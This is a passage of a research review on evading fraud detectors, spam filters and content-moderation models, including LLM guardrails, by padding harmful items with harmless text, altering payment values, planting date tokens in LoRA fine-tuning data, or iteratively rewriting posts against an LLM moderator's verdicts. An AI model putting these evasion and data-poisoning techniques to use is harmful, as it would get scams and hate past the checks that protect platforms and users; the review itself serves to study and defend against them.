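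Larger gangs gained more. CARE-GNN's miss rate on news articles rose from 48.0% to 58.7% for gangs with at most ten members and direct neighbours, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for those with more than 1,000. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are especially dangerous, but the larger gangs could also add more nodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The study also merged all types of link into one, so CARE-GNN couldn't filter each type differently. Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors examine how a node's neighbourhood divides into groups, or train on simulated attacks, but tested neither.

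### Changing the payment itself

Camouflage for a stolen card would mean adding ordinary purchases around the fraudulent one. Recent studies of card fraud mostly test changes to the values of the fraudulent payment itself, which is closer to disguise. These changes can reduce how much the thief steals, as when a thief lowers a payment from $900 to $60 to avoid suspicion.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a thief can choose values such as the amount but can't change the card's history. Detectors also use averages and totals from the histories of the card and the payment terminal, which the thief usually can't see. The thief has few chances to experiment, since each attempt is a real fraud and a failure may get the card blocked. But the payment doesn't have to look normal to a person, because investigators examine only the few payments that the system flags.

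They compared two strategies, mimicry and FRAUD-RLA. In mimicry, the attacker studies genuine payments and draws new values from the same statistical distribution. FRAUD-RLA needs no genuine payments. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries values, gets a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't, and gradually favours the values that work. The table shows the percentage of fraudulent payments that passed under each strategy, with mimicry represented by its best version in each case.

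| Data and features the attacker controls | Detector | Mimicry | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, all features | Random forest | 86 | 15 | 75 |
| Simulated payments, all features | Neural network | 90 | 72 | 89 |
| Simulated payments, no history features | Random forest | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| Simulated payments, no history features | Neural network | 33 | 80 | 97 |
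| Real payments, a quarter of features | Random forest | 34 | 46 | 64 |
| Real payments, a quarter of features | Neural network | 26 | 88 | 96 |

On the simulated payments, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, missed 18% of frauds when nobody was trying to evade it. A thief who couldn't change the history features gained little against it, even after 4,000 attempts. The neural network missed 19% of ordinary frauds but almost all of those that FRAUD-RLA produced. Two detectors that miss similar shares of ordinary frauds can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker evades them.

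The success rates count a $1 fraud the same as a $1,000 fraud, so they don't show how much money a thief would make. Lunghi and colleagues also trained the detectors on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, whereas real fraud is rare. The features of the real payments were anonymised as mathematical mixtures of the original values. The researchers randomly chose which of these features the attacker controlled, which is a kind of control no actual thief has.

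*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same European card payments and changed every feature of a fraudulent payment by 2.2, in whichever direction made a logistic regression classifier less likely to flag it. The share of frauds the classifier caught fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered payments that fooled it, 34 also fooled a random forest.

This shows that two quite different classifiers can share a weakness, but it doesn't show that a thief could exploit it. One payment's amount changed from 19.73 to 17.53, a change anyone could make. But 28 of the 30 features were anonymised mixtures, and Fok and colleagues did not check whether any real payment could produce the altered values.

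### Attacks that have to be possible

Camouflage in a graph seldom raises this problem, because an added review is something an account can actually post. Altered financial records can be impossible. A program that treats every feature as an adjustable number may produce a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. It may also change a loan without changing the monthly instalment, which has to satisfy

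instalment = *L* × *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

where *L* is the amount borrowed, *r* the monthly interest rate and *t* the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,000, the instalment has to fall to $299, or a simple check will reject the record before the classifier scores it.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rules matter by attacking a neural network in several ways, with the same limit on how far each feature could move. One method ignored the rules during the attack and discarded the impossible records afterwards. Another repaired each record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version also froze the features that an attacker can't control, such as credit-bureau records. The table shows the average number of successful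 attacks that satisfied all the rules.

| Data | Discard impossible records afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair and freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack changed thousands of the loan model's predictions but nearly always broke a rule in doing so. The first column alone might therefore make the model look safe. An attacker who follows the rules from the start can find hundreds of times as many workable changes.

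Freezing features helped the attack on loans, probably because it prevented errors that the repair step missed. That step fixed only the instalment, and without freezing, about a quarter of the successful attacks still broke another rule, such as having more open accounts than accounts in total. The number of changed predictions, possible or not, was about 2,830 in both cases. Borrowers report many of the loan features themselves, and the model relied heavily on those features. For the online payments, the useful evidence was mostly in features that the attacker couldn't change, so freezing them stopped nearly all of the attacks.

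These numbers include all predictions that changed in either direction, even honest records that the model began to flag, so they are not counts of successful frauds. The Lending Club data also concerns failure to repay loans, which is not necessarily fraud. Zeng and colleagues limited the statistical size of the changes, not their cost to an attacker.

The choice of test can change which model looks safest. In a separate attack on the online payments, counting impossible records made the neural network look best and XGBoost, a widely used model built from decision trees, look worst. When Zeng and colleagues discarded those records, the two swapped places. A bank that relied on the first test could therefore choose the wrong model, though discarding records afterwards is also an unreliable test, as the loan results show.

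Of the defences tried for the neural network, adversarial training worked best on all three datasets in the table. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall and are higher for better detectors. On the loans, the strictest attack had reduced the score from 0.308 to 0.105, and adversarial training raised it to 0.316. The improvements on the other two datasets were smaller, from 0.412 to 0.453 for online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 for simulated card payments. Limiting extreme values before classification, a simpler defence, didn't help on the loans and made the results worse on the other two.

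## Are large language models harder to fool this way?

A large language model can judge a post without training on labelled posts. The operator writes the rule into the model's instructions, adds the post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models such instructions in *EvoHarmBench*. Their rule on advertising bans posts with explicit contact details, allows vague invitations to get in touch, and tells the model to pass a post if the evidence is weak.

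Under a similar rule against prize scams, a paragraph about school is irrelevant. The model has no fixed weight of −2.30 for "homework". It also uses word order and meaning, so it could tell the padded scam from the notice about a school baking contest, which the four-word classifier could not. A model not trained on a platform's labelled posts can't have learned the coincidental patterns in those posts. Wan and colleagues' reversed tone cue severely degraded the trained classifiers but hardly affected language models working from a prompt, though those were already little better than guessing.

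Large language models are not always much more accurate than older classifiers. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) compares them on a difficult dataset of implicit hate speech. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 75.7% right, RoBERTa 73.8%, Google's Gemma-7B 72.8%, and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, 69.4%. Adding artificially varied texts to the training data reduced DistilBERT's accuracy to 55.1% but gpt-oss-20b's only to 70.6%. These accuracy figures don't measure how easily a sender can hide hate speech behind other content.

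There are also reasons to expect language models to fail. A model given a written rule may still base its verdict on other things, because it computes the verdict from its whole input. That can include text the recipient never sees, such as the hidden text that changed GPT-4o mini's reading of a phishing email in the Talos demonstration. The model may also have learned, before anyone used it as a moderator, that encyclopedia prose or a polite tone usually goes with safe content. And many operators do train language models on labelled examples, which brings back the shortcuts in those examples.

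### Harmless passages around a harmful request

Hardly anyone has measured how adding only irrelevant, harmless text to a post affects a current language-model moderator's verdict. The closest experiments concern guardrails for AI systems. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents and attach them to a user's request. It compared verdicts on 6,795 harmful requests with and without five Wikipedia passages attached to each. It tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

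The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3% to 24% across models. Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards, did worst. For every 100 harmful requests, it missed about 22 that it had caught before and caught about 2 that it had missed, a net loss of about 19.

She and her colleagues also tested 1,569 safe requests, chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The passages changed about 14% of these verdicts, but this time most of the changes were corrections, with the guardrails no longer flagging safe requests. The passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether the request was harmful or not, just as "homework" lowers the score of both a scam and an honest notice. Mere confusion should have caused errors in both directions. They suggest that the models associate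 informative prose with safety, or that they default to "safe" when the input becomes more complex.

Randomly chosen passages changed the guardrails' verdicts, as did passages on the same subject as the request, which might reasonably make an ambiguous request look more innocent. The random passages had less effect than the relevant ones on three of the five guardrails, but more on Llama Guard 4 and slightly more on Llama Guard 2. A single passage caused many of the changes, and adding more passages caused few others.

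If language models can recognise filler as irrelevant, telling them to ignore it should help. She and colleagues rewrote the instructions to say that the input might contain retrieved documents, which the model should disregard. Three of the five guardrails then changed fewer verdicts, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer reduced its rate of changed verdicts by only about half a percentage point. With the same setting, the smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of space before reaching a verdict about a fifth of the time.

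In a second test, the guardrails judged an AI system's reply, and the passages were added to the request instead of the reply. The passages still changed 8.4% of verdicts. Nobody chose these passages to fool a guardrail, so a sender who tested different ones might change more. But requests to a chatbot differ from scams and abusive posts, and these models are smaller than the strongest ones platforms can now use.

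Longer additions can do more damage, as they did in the LongGuard test. Ghorbanpour and Fraser help explain why. When given one sentence at a time, their three models caught 70% to 98% of the harmful ones but also flagged many harmless ones. In long lists, they flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often chose the wrong ones. A moderator that judges a whole post at once may only need to detect that something in it is harmful, so its accuracy might drop less than theirs did.

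### The effect of an apology

Some shortcuts come from the way people train language models to behave. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology tends to appear in safe answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether language models rely on apologies when they judge safety. They asked 11 models to compare a chatbot's answer with the same answer preceded by an apology and say which was safer. Both versions were equally safe, so the right response was a tie.

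GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology as safer. Its net preference, the percentage of choices for the apology minus the percentage against it, was 97. GPT-4o scored 83 and Llama 3 70B scored 66. Cohere's Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2, but the smaller Command R scored −49, meaning it tended to judge the apologetic version less safe. Other additions had smaller or opposite effects. A made-up citation often made an answer look less safe, and a friendly offer of further help usually made little difference.

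The effect was much smaller when the models compared two different answers, which is how developers normally use them. Adding an apology to one answer then changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. A platform moderator usually judges one post against a rule, and nobody knows whether an apology would have a large effect there. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. The experiment does show that a model can follow a co-occurrence shortcut even when its operator has not trained it on any labelled posts.

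Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and agreeing more often with human judges didn't make a model more resistant either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had three models with opposing biases vote. The panel did better than most single models but still favoured apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest, but did not test, asking a narrower question, such as whether the answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer. That is closer to judging a post against a written rule.

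### Shortcuts from fine-tuning

An operator who wants a cheaper or more specialised moderator can fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights. Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA, leaves them fixed and trains a small correction to each of the chosen weight matrices, which are the large grids of numbers that make up the model:

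new matrix = *W* + *B* × *A*

Here *W* is the original matrix, and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices whose shared dimension is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. For a matrix of this size, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers at rank 1 and about 524,000 at rank 64, or 3% of the original number.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. In their clearest test, they added a date to every training review with one label and to none with the other. They then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, positive and negative, and counted how often the model predicted each label.

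| Model | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in negative training reviews | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in positive training reviews | 512 | 24,488 |

A single date determined about 98% of the predictions, regardless of the review's content. If a moderation dataset had the same flaw, with dates only in harmless posts, a sender could get almost any harmful post past a model trained on it by adding a date.

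The other experiments used film reviews, financial news, general-knowledge questions and short biographies. The models ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, with another test at 24 billion. Mateos Salles and colleagues planted dates, country names or HTML tags in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training examples with one label. The planted material was either a single insertion or 5% to 10% of the text, and its position made little difference. HTML tags, which the recipient of an email would not see, also worked.

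In most of these tests, the planted material appeared with the same label as in training, and the researchers measured how much it raised accuracy compared with clean text. When half of one label's reviews contained planted material and it made up 10% of the text, the smallest model gained 20 percentage points at rank 1 and 7 at rank 64. The 24-billion-parameter model gained 12 points, but Llama 3 8B gained less than 1. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a model's size doesn't protect it. The 24-billion-parameter model's gain supports this conclusion. Llama 3's small gain doesn't contradict it, because a model that gets 95% of clean reviews right can gain at most 5 points, however much it relies on the planted material.

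Choosing a different rank is not a reliable defence. Higher ranks generally reduced reliance on the planted material when there was a lot of it, but often increased that reliance when there was only one item. Training the smallest model for 60 times as long at rank 1 cut the gain from 20 points to 5. A cue that predicts the label perfectly would probably cause the same problem with any training method, although the title attributes it to LoRA.

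Someone evading a filter usually can't poison its training data by planting links between tokens and labels. Links that occur naturally are mostly weaker than planted ones. In the clean versions of the four datasets, Mateos Salles and colleagues found few or no single tokens that strongly predicted a label. Moderation data can be more skewed, as in the collection where one account had written 99% of the racist tweets. Leftover markup or a template used for only one kind of post could also create a strong link by accident.

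They suggest looking for such links in the model's attention. A model that relies on a planted token concentrates its attention on that token, which lowers the entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread. In one example, the entropy was 6.9 with planted dates and 7.6 without. They recommend inspecting the data if the entropy for one label is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other.

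Grammar checkers did not reliably remove the planted tokens. Having another language model paraphrase the text reduced the attack's success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing usually removed HTML tags and stray punctuation but tended to keep dates and names because they looked like part of the meaning. In eight settings where more than three-quarters of the planted tokens survived, the attack still succeeded 62% to 85% of the time. A faithful paraphrase would probably also keep a paragraph about school, since it too would look like part of the meaning.

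*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) tested associations between words and labels that were already in the data. Tang and Li fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on collections of real email. They then added words to spam that appeared only in legitimate messages, which they had identified by studying a different, simpler classifier. The table shows the percentage of spam that each filter missed in a collection of business email.

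| Where the words went | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No words added | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After the first sentence | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| After the second sentence | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| After the third sentence | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| At the end | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Tang and Li attribute the pattern to early words shaping how a language model processes the rest. A simpler explanation is that the filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message. Words added at the start can fill most or all of that space, leaving little or no room for the spam, while the filters never read words added at the end of a longer message. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a model that read the whole email would recognise the added words as filler. Both models are also far weaker than those now used to judge posts from written instructions.

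### Disguised texts and altered images

Larger experiments on recent commercial systems test disguised harmful content, such as coded words, so they can't show how those systems handle added harmless content. A model's ability to decode a coded word may not predict whether it ignores a harmless story about school.

Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 harmful texts that had got past moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms before users reported them. The writers had disguised the texts using methods such as sound-alike characters, split characters and coded expressions. Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the texts against written rules and missed 38.4% on average. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest, 31.7%.

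The models caught more than 60% of the texts that the platforms had missed. That is encouraging, but it isn't a fair comparison with the platforms' own classifiers, since the collection includes only texts that those classifiers missed. Jian and colleagues also didn't measure how many harmless posts the language models would wrongly block.

Another language model then rewrote the texts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's verdicts as feedback. The average miss rate rose to 80.3%, counting only rewrites that an automated check judged to have kept their harmful meaning. The rate was lowest for abusive texts, at 62.5%, and highest for pornographic ones, at 91.7%. Some rewrites imitated the innocent tone of official notices, but they still reworded the harmful message. The results depended heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73% with the first rewriting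 model, 40% with a second and 12% with a third, which mostly refused or produced harmless text.

Fine-tuning did little to help smaller moderation models. Jian and colleagues used LoRA to train three of them on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. After the 12 rounds of rewriting, one model's miss rate was 3 points lower than without the training, and the other two did slightly worse with it.

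*Old Tricks, New Models* tested OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's image services, also by changing only the harmful content itself, using blurring, noise and altered colours. OpenAI says it built its service on GPT-4o, while Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about theirs to classify them. Of the pornographic images that each service had originally flagged, inverting the colours got 44% past Amazon's, 8% past OpenAI's and 6% past Google's. One kind of noise, limited to keep the picture fairly similar to the original, got 46% past Amazon's, 30% past OpenAI's and 32% past Google's. OpenAI's service therefore had no clear advantage over Google's. It was also less reliable on other material. Inverting the colours got 21% of the hateful memes it had flagged past it, and 35% of images from a set showing sexual content, violence or self-harm.

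## How can a defender find the shortcuts a classifier uses?

Ordinary tests don't reveal shortcuts, because the test items usually come from the same source as the training items. In the four-word example, a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless posts from the same source would have "homework" in about 10 harmful posts and 100 harmless ones. A classifier that passed every post containing that word would miss at most 10 more harmful posts and get all 100 harmless ones right, so its test accuracy could go up even though anyone could evade it by adding that word. To find the shortcut, a defender has to test the classifier on items in which the feature no longer predicts the label.

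### Adding harmless content to harmful items

The simplest check is to add irrelevant text to harmful items that the classifier already catches, then score them again. A prize scam is still a scam with a paragraph about school below it, so the label should stay the same and nobody has to label the new items. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which compares two outputs of a program instead of checking each against a known answer.

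*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to commercial moderation software. The team first studied 2,000 real messages, 1,476 of them toxic, and found 121 that their writers had altered to evade moderation. From these they derived eleven kinds of change. In the worst case, 83.9% of texts altered in these ways got past Google's software. But many of the changes disguised the text, for example by swapping in look-alike characters, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of added text. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) extends the method to images, and includes harmless text and harmless pictures among the additions that real users make.

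The defender should measure both the change in score and the change in the share of items caught. Adding "homework" lowers every score in the four-word classifier by 2.30. If the threshold is 0, the added word lets through only the harmful posts that had scored between 0 and 2.30. If 5% of the test posts are in that range, the share caught falls by 5 percentage points, which may look tolerable. The change in score shows that the posts still caught have also moved closer to the threshold, so a second word could let many more through.

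Defenders can choose effective additions more easily than senders because they have the training data and can look up which words have the most negative log-odds weights. They should also try neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of innocent-looking words from dilution. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested dilution by keeping the harmful sentences fixed and counting the harmless ones they added, since a token count would depend on the wording and the model.

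Results from one system don't reliably predict how another will behave. The guardrails in the LongGuard test caught far fewer harmful texts when they were placed inside long harmless passages. But *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) added 1,000 to 16,000 harmless tokens to harmful requests and found that the padded requests succeeded at most 5% of the time against any of six systems, though it cautions that this result is weaker than it looks.

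### Innocent items with suspicious words

In the reverse check, the defender gives the classifier harmless items containing words that often appear in harmful ones. A classifier that flags "I am a gay man" is reacting to the word "gay" rather than to the sentence's meaning. This check can also show whether a defence makes the classifier wrongly block more posts.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, "gay" would have a log-odds weight of about +2.5 in a word-count classifier, slightly more than "prize" in the four-word example.

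They put 51 identity terms into sentence templates to make 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Then they compared the false positive rate for each term with the overall rate:

gap = sum over all terms of |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

A gap of 0 would mean that the classifier was equally likely to flag harmless sentences about every group. To reduce the gap, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to give the most skewed terms more harmless examples. The gap shrank by 29%, but it grew by 5% when they instead added the same number of randomly chosen extracts.

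On ordinary test comments, the AUC was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after it, so the standard test didn't show that one model had a much stronger shortcut than the other. However, template sentences are simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later provided a large set of real comments labeled for the identities they mention, and measures of bias that don't depend on the threshold.

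Commercial services still had the problem in 2024. That year, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five of them with more than five million queries (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). In one test, they replaced words for minority groups with words for majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences with the majority-group word.

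Hartmann and colleagues also looked for the words behind each mistake by hiding different combinations of words in the misclassified text and calculating each word's average effect on the score, called its Shapley value. "Lucky" was among the five strongest contributors to missed hate speech for three of the services. When the researchers read a sample of the missed texts, they attributed 4% to 9% of the misses to positive words, depending on the service.

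This is some of the most direct evidence that commercial moderation services use shortcuts that lead them to label text as harmless. But the positive words were already in these texts, many of which were machine-generated and expressed hate only indirectly. A defender would still need to add "lucky" to other hateful texts to find out whether a sender could use the word to evade detection.

### HateCheck

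A test suite collects many such checks so that defenders can run the same ones on different classifiers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built one, *HateCheck*, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. It has 29 tests with a total of 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that each differ as little as possible from a hateful one.

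They tested two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial tools, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows each classifier's percentage accuracy on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
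| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | Harmless | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

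Perspective and the BERT models handled swearing well but mostly misclassified sentences that rejected a hateful phrase. SiftNinja did well on most of the harmless cases only because it labelled nearly everything harmless. A good result on the reverse check therefore means little unless the classifier also catches the matching hateful cases.

The two BERT models had average F1 scores across the hateful and non-hateful classes of 0.708 and 0.703 on ordinary test tweets from their own collections. Yet the first model got only 35% of cases about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The second got 37% of cases about disabled people right, compared with 71% for the first model. The models have the same design, so Röttger and colleagues think the difference shows how much the training data matters.

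HateCheck has no test for added harmless content, and its cases average only nine words. But a defender could create such a test by adding irrelevant text to the 2,563 hateful cases and comparing the classifier's results on the original and edited versions.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts the suite to ten more languages. Researchers have also tested newer models on the original. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 mislabelled 94% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models from Chinese companies, and the worst of them on such sentences mislabelled only 16%. All four had a balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, above 95%. The cases have been public for years, so some of this improvement may come from models having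 seen them in training.

Wang and Song found a weakness in one highly accurate model, Hy4 Preview, by comparing sentences that were identical except for the group they named. The model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. Its explanations often described the hatred of women as personal dislike. When they gave it a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic, the difference fell to 6.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

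Comparing identical sentences also helped to rule out a suspected shortcut. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. In identical sentences, the excess was only 3.6 points. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

All these checks depend on somebody suspecting a feature first. UNMASK, published in August 2026, automates that step. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training items in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether a post contains "homework". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it is wrong.

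After merging near-duplicates, the program runs every rule on the 5,000 items. It keeps a rule if the pattern is linked to a label more strongly than expected by chance, and if the link also appears in a set of items held back for checking. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5 in both sets. In a collection of online comments, 1,695 proposed rules shrank to 223 distinct ones. The program then selected the ten that scored best on the strength of the link, the share of the label's items that contain the pattern, and how reliably the pattern predicts the label.

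The program next checks whether the classifier relies on a pattern by examining items where the pattern points to the wrong label. For "homework", these would be harmful posts containing the word. If the classifier labels them harmless more often than it does harmful posts without the word, the pattern goes on to the final test.

That test uses counterfactual examples, which are copies of training items with minimal edits that change either the true label or one suspected shortcut. GPT-4o edits each copy to remove the pattern without changing the label. The rule's code then checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited copy without access to the original label. Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the linked label by an average of more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

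This test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa in the task of judging how two sentences relate. The strongest patterns involved words shared by both sentences, and reducing this overlap lowered the predicted probability that one sentence follows from the other by 11 to 15 points.

It confirmed no shortcuts for sentiment, where removing words such as "terrible" moved the prediction by less than 1 point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. However, a bad review usually contains other criticism, so removing one word may change little, while adding "excellent" to the same review might still have a large effect. Removing a pattern therefore can't replace the simpler check of adding it to items with the opposite label.

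The method confirmed all ten patterns in the online comments, where the classifiers had to detect toxicity. The table shows how many percentage points the predicted probability of toxicity fell after the edits.

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Names of racial, religious or sexual groups (six patterns) | 43.0 to 52.1 | 42.6 to 51.0 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | 48.3 | 48.4 |
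| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

Insults are a doubtful entry on this list, since they are often what makes a comment toxic. The rest are plausible shortcuts, and GPT-4o found the group names without any list of identities. But all ten patterns push the verdict towards "toxic", so a sender could not exploit any of them by adding harmless content. One likely reason is that UNMASK favours common patterns, and harmless comments cover so many subjects that no single pattern appears in a large share of them.

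Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to select balanced training items and retrained only the last layer of each classifier. They divided the comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, and measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst group. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand, so the automatic rules worked about as well.

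A simpler search produced much of the improvement. When Ravuru and Srivastava started from counts of single words instead of GPT-4o's proposals and applied the same statistical tests, BERT reached 68.2%. These results measure errors on comments about different groups, so they don't show whether either retrained classifier would catch a toxic comment after someone added a harmless paragraph to it.

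### What these tests can miss

UNMASK can find only patterns that GPT-4o proposes and can express as code. Such code can count words or compare lengths, but it can't reliably detect a cheerful tone or a side topic, which Zhou and colleagues showed can also become shortcuts. Most of the patterns UNMASK found in the sentence task were already well known from earlier research, some of which may have been in GPT-4o's training data. This makes the task an easier test than a platform's private data would be.

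The edits may also change more than the researchers intend. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the true label and 98 removed the pattern. Some of the failed edits softened the original, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". Such an edit could change the prediction because the meaning changed, which would make the pattern look like a shortcut when it isn't one.

The test can also miss a shortcut when the pattern is rare. The pattern with an odds ratio of 10 that failed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa had only 27 usable edits. Removing it lowered the predicted probability by about 7 points, more than the required 3, but the result wasn't statistically significant. With so few edits, the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size, so the classifiers may well use this pattern.

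Combinations of features are harder to test than single features. In the online comments, GPT-4o removed several patterns at once, so the drops in the table may overstate what each pattern contributes. When GPT-4o had to remove one pattern and leave the others, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. Added words can also have a combined effect. In the four-word example, the scam got past a threshold of 0.5 only with both "homework" and "recipe", so a test that adds one word at a time and checks only the verdict would miss the weakness. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, which is too many to test, but the drop in score after adding each word alone shows which pairs to try.

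Senders can also change their additions after the test. After Wang and colleagues retrained a moderation model on their altered texts, at most 5.9% of such texts got through. That is a large improvement against the eleven kinds of change they tested, but a sender can look for others. Röttger and colleagues similarly warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. A defender can imitate a real attack more closely by searching for new additions after each retraining, using the classifier's verdicts to guide the search as Lowd and Meek did with spam filters.

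## Does retraining remove the shortcut?

A defender who discovers that "homework" lowers a scam's score can retrain the classifier on different data or change the training objective. Either approach can greatly weaken a shortcut that the defender knows about and has examples of, but doesn't limit what a sender can do with a new one.

### Training on examples of the attack

The defender can use adversarial training, which here means adding harmless text to harmful posts, keeping the label "harmful" and retraining the classifier on them. Harmless words then appear in harmful posts often enough that they no longer predict that a post is harmless.

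In the four-word example, "homework" appears in 10 of the 1,000 harmful posts and 100 of the 1,000 harmless ones. If the defender adds it to 90 more harmful posts, it becomes equally common in both sets and its weight rises from −2.30 to 0. The scam padded with "homework" and "recipe" then scores 3.69 − 1.61 = 2.08 instead of −0.22. The odds that it is harmful are now 8 to 1, so the classifier catches it.

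But "recipe" keeps its weight of −1.61, because the defender didn't add it to any of the new examples. A sender who adds "recipe" and two other words of the same strength gets the scam past the classifier again. A neural network might generalise a little further, from "homework" to other words about school, but the new examples give it no direct evidence about a paragraph on gardening.

In the experiments described earlier, Lowd and Meek's filters and most of Gröndahl and colleagues' models recovered against the kind of addition they had been retrained on, but Stimberg and colleagues' image models improved much less on new alterations.

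The defender can also overcorrect by adding "homework" to all 1,000 harmful posts. The word's weight would then be ln(1,000/100) = +2.30, and the classifier would start to treat school talk as a sign of a scam. Adding the same text to harmless posts as well avoids this. If the defender adds "homework" to a random half of each set, it appears in about 505 harmful and 550 harmless posts, and its weight is −0.09.

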